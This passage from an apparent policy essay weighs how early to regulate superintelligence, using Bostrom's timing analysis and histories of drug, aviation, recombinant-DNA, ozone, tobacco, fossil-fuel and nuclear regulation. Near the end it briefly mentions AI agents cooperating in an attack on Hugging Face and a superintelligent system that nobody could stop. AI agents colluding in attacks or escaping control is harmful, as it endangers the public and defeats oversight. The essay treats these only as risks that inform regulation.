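Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he says in a note to the forum version that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Including future generations changes the answer greatly. About 62 million people die each year. If each of them lost 1,400 years of life because of a year's delay, the total loss would be about 87 billion years. But if humanity could otherwise survive for a million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, extinction would eliminate 10,000 trillion years of life. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 115,000.

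People alive today also have different interests. An 80-year-old may not live to benefit from a ten-year delay, while a healthy child has time to wait. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept the risk. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch. But these calculations don't account for whether those people agree to the risk, which matters a great deal to supporters of prohibition.

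A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that readers would cite it as a general argument for speed, though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. His reading is a little unfair, since the paper often recommends waiting and says it doesn't support any particular policy, but those qualifications are much harder to remember than the 97 per cent figure.

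### Rules that are hard to repeal

In the worked example, the restriction is temporary, but a government might never lift it. Suppose the restriction has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, which would mean losing another 200 in benefits. The expected loss from restricting first doubles to 40, and is then lower than the expected loss from waiting only if *q* is below about 0.2. Dean Ball's worry that rules are hard to undo can therefore change the answer even for someone who accepts every other number in the example.

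Bostrom describes how the launch of superintelligence could be postponed repeatedly. When the planned date arrives, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but it might not if a single international body controlled the decision. If a pause comes too early, however, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when the danger is greater.

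Waiting doesn't guarantee a better rule, because a government that acts only after a disaster may legislate in a panic, and its rule could be just as hard to repeal as an early one. If legislators give an early restriction an expiry date, they could also decide beforehand what evidence would justify renewing it.

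## What earlier technologies show about regulating before or after harm

Governments have had to choose whether to regulate drugs, aircraft, genetic engineering and several other technologies before or after they caused harm. Dario Amodei wants to regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and Max Tegmark has suggested a standard like the one for new drugs. American regulators now approve aircraft and drugs before companies can sell them, but Congress gave them their powers in stages, often after people had died.

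### Drug law after two disasters

Under a 1906 law, American companies could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had safely used as tablets and powder to treat infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested this elixir for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

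Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have shown the danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all the elixir that people had not yet drunk, but only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so officials could seize it as misbranded. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

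A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths. The new law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

The new law helped when an American company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence weak and sent the application back. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects. But after reading that it could damage nerves, she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had studied how drugs reach the fetus. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the danger in late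 1961, while the company was still awaiting approval.

Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. In *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, FDA historian John Swann puts the number in the United States at about 17. About ten of those cases came from tablets that a drug company distributed through more than 1,000 doctors in what it called an investigation. The 1938 drug law did little to control such trials. A rule that covers only the release of AI models would leave a similar gap before release.

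Congress closed the gap in October 1962 by passing a bill from Senator Estes Kefauver. The bill had grown out of his investigation of drug prices and had stalled until his staff told the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. The law tightened control of drug trials, but its most important provision required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide's dangers. A disaster can evidently win support for a law without determining its contents.

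The change probably delayed some useful drugs and blocked others. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the change and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, so the fall overstates what patients lost.

### Air traffic control after the Grand Canyon

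Leaders of aviation companies urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The government then began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

By the mid-1950s, American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the aviation agency's funding had fallen. Outside busy areas, pilots relied mostly on sight to avoid other aircraft. There were 80 midair collisions over the United States from 1950 to 1955, none of them between two large airliners. The Harding Report, a government-commissioned study, warned that the need for better traffic management had become critical.

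On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes how a controller in Salt Lake City had received both planes' positions about 18 minutes earlier. Both were at 21,000 feet and expected to reach the same line at 10:31. The controller did not warn the pilots, and the rules did not require him to.

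A presidential adviser recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, but it took "several major air tragedies" to get Congress to act, according to *Air Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. Congress created the FAA in August 1958, after two more collisions that spring. A collision over New York still killed 134 people in 1960.

Both industries ended up with rules that apply before harm, though supporters of iterative regulation can fairly say that nobody designed these agencies in advance. The FDA gained the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market 32 years after the first federal drug law, and Congress took another 24 years to require proof that drugs worked. But legislators learned little from the disasters that specialists could not have told them earlier. Each time, somebody had already drafted a bill or begun a plan, but it got enough votes only after people died.

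### Recombinant DNA: restrictions before any known harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that another biologist phoned Berg in 1971 to object that such genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg postponed the work.

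Three years later, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) notes that *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, lives in human intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg and his colleagues knew of no case of harm, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

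The request delayed worthwhile research. At a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale had argued that precautions would slow the fight against cancer and that scientists should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Many scientists protested against the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

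In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk. The lowest level required ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the highest required airlocks, showers and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The standards were to be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

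The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these proposals into guidelines in June 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject, but none became law. The NIH's director preferred guidelines partly because he could revise them more easily than a law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

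From January 1979 the NIH eased the containment rules for *E. coli* experiments, because none had caused harm. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new guidelines also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

An absence of accidents can mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. But NIH researchers also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that the DNA in this form was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. If the early rules were excessive, they were a small mistake, since the pause lasted about seven months and the strictest guidelines less than three years.

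### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was also based on partial evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but researchers had not yet established the cause when governments signed the treaty.

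The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. But it provided for regular scientific reviews, and members could vote to tighten the cuts without ratifying a new treaty. After research confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, members agreed in 1990 to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. A United Nations scientific panel now expects ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

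The Asilomar rules started strict and became looser, while the ozone treaty started moderate and became stricter. Both worked largely because officials could change them quickly. Ball's objection that early rules are hard to undo is therefore a better argument for making rules easy to revise than for having none.

### When evidence did not lead to action

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to show what happens when a company knows more about a danger than the public does. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies publicly stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning that smoking "may be hazardous", and weaker federal regulation overrode the states' attempts to do more. Companies settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated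 cost of $200–240 billion over 25 years.

Oil companies had a similar advantage. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues cite a British government review that put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 per cent of world output a year, compared with losses of 5 to 20 per cent from not acting.

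They say they are not claiming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Unlike tobacco executives, AI executives have warned publicly about their own products, but their companies still control most of the evidence about their models.

The same paper's example of the internet involves no deception. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses years before a student's program got out of control in 1988 and infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The courts punished the student, but the weaknesses remained and became expensive to remove once businesses depended on the network. A regulator in the 1970s might not have been able to fix them without also preventing much of what made the internet useful.

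### Nuclear licensing and the cost of caution

Nuclear power is the usual example of too much caution. The United States began requiring licences for commercial reactors in 1954, before it had any. Officials knew from weapons and laboratory accidents that radiation could kill, but they had little experience of how power reactors failed. The rules multiplied in the 1970s, and again after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released little radiation.

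Economists disagree about how much these rules contributed to the industry's decline. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American costs rose steeply, especially for reactors under construction in 1979, while South Korea's fell. South Korea licenses its reactors too, so a licensing requirement alone cannot explain the difference. Rules that changed during construction may explain more of it. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the rise in American costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour, only some of which resulted from safety rules. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

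If licensing did hold nuclear power back, it led to deaths, because utilities burned more coal instead. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. Nobody can identify the people more reactors would have saved, so officials face less pressure over excessive caution than over an accident. Until 2024, Congress had not told the nuclear regulator to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power.

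### The cases compared

The delay in this table runs from an early clear warning to the first important rule.

| Case | Warning | Delay | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | A reform bill from 1933, and published evidence that the solvent was toxic | 5 years, or 8 months after the first reported deaths | Proof of safety before sale (1938) | Kept thalidomide off the American market |
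| Thalidomide | Doctors linked it to birth defects in November 1961 | 11 months | Proof that drugs work, and control of trials (1962) | Better evidence, but fewer new drugs |
| Midair collisions | 80 collisions in 1950–55, and the Harding Report | About 3 years | A single aviation agency (1958) | Collisions eventually became much rarer |
| Recombinant DNA | A colleague's objection in 1971 | 3 years to the pause, 5 to the guidelines | Voluntary pause (1974), then containment rules (1976) | No known epidemic, and looser rules from 1979 |
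| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's calculation in 1974 | 13 years | Cuts in CFCs (1987) | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Tobacco | Studies linking smoking to cancer from 1950 | 16 years | A mild warning on packets (1966) | Decades of avoidable deaths |
| Fossil fuels | The industry's own study in 1968 | 24 years | A climate treaty without binding cuts (1992) | Warming continues |
| Nuclear power | Known effects of radiation | None | Licences from the start (1954) | Few accidents, but construction stalled for disputed reasons |

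In these eight cases, the delay often had little to do with missing evidence. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate different mistakes, they can't show which mistake is more common.

### How well the cases fit superintelligence

Few companies can build frontier models, which makes AI easier to regulate than most of these technologies. The ozone treaty benefited from the small number of CFC producers, and the Asilomar rules benefited from the NIH's control over research money. However, an AI company that pauses may lose billions of dollars, while the scientists who paused in 1974 gave up some months of research. CFC producers could sell substitutes, but a company that gives up superintelligence can sell only weaker AI in its place. Open-weight models may also increase the number of developers regulators have to watch.

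Superintelligence differs most from aircraft and drugs in its worst case. Each crash or poisoning killed a limited number of people, and everyone else could change the rules afterwards. Amodei's comparison with aircraft works reasonably well for a model that helps criminals break into computers, but not for a system that nobody could stop. The epidemic that biologists feared in 1974 is a closer match for such a system, and they stopped the riskiest experiments before anyone was hurt.

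Regulators can also test drugs and aircraft much better than AI. Animal tests would have exposed the poison in the elixir, and no drug behaves differently because it is in a trial. Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to build a comparable weakness into a superintelligence. Even good tests of individual products can miss dangers that come from products operating together. Both airliners over the Grand Canyon were working normally, so stricter certification of each aircraft would not have prevented the collision. Similarly, testing single agents would probably have missed the cooperation behind the attack on Hugging Face.

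AI is also changing much faster than any of these technologies did. A drug doesn't change during the seven to eight years that Amodei says it usually takes to get through American or European regulation. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow about 90-fold in the 26 months between the Grand Canyon collision and the law that created the FAA. It would quadruple even in the eight months Congress took to act after the first elixir deaths, and Congress acted that fast only because it already had a bill to pass.
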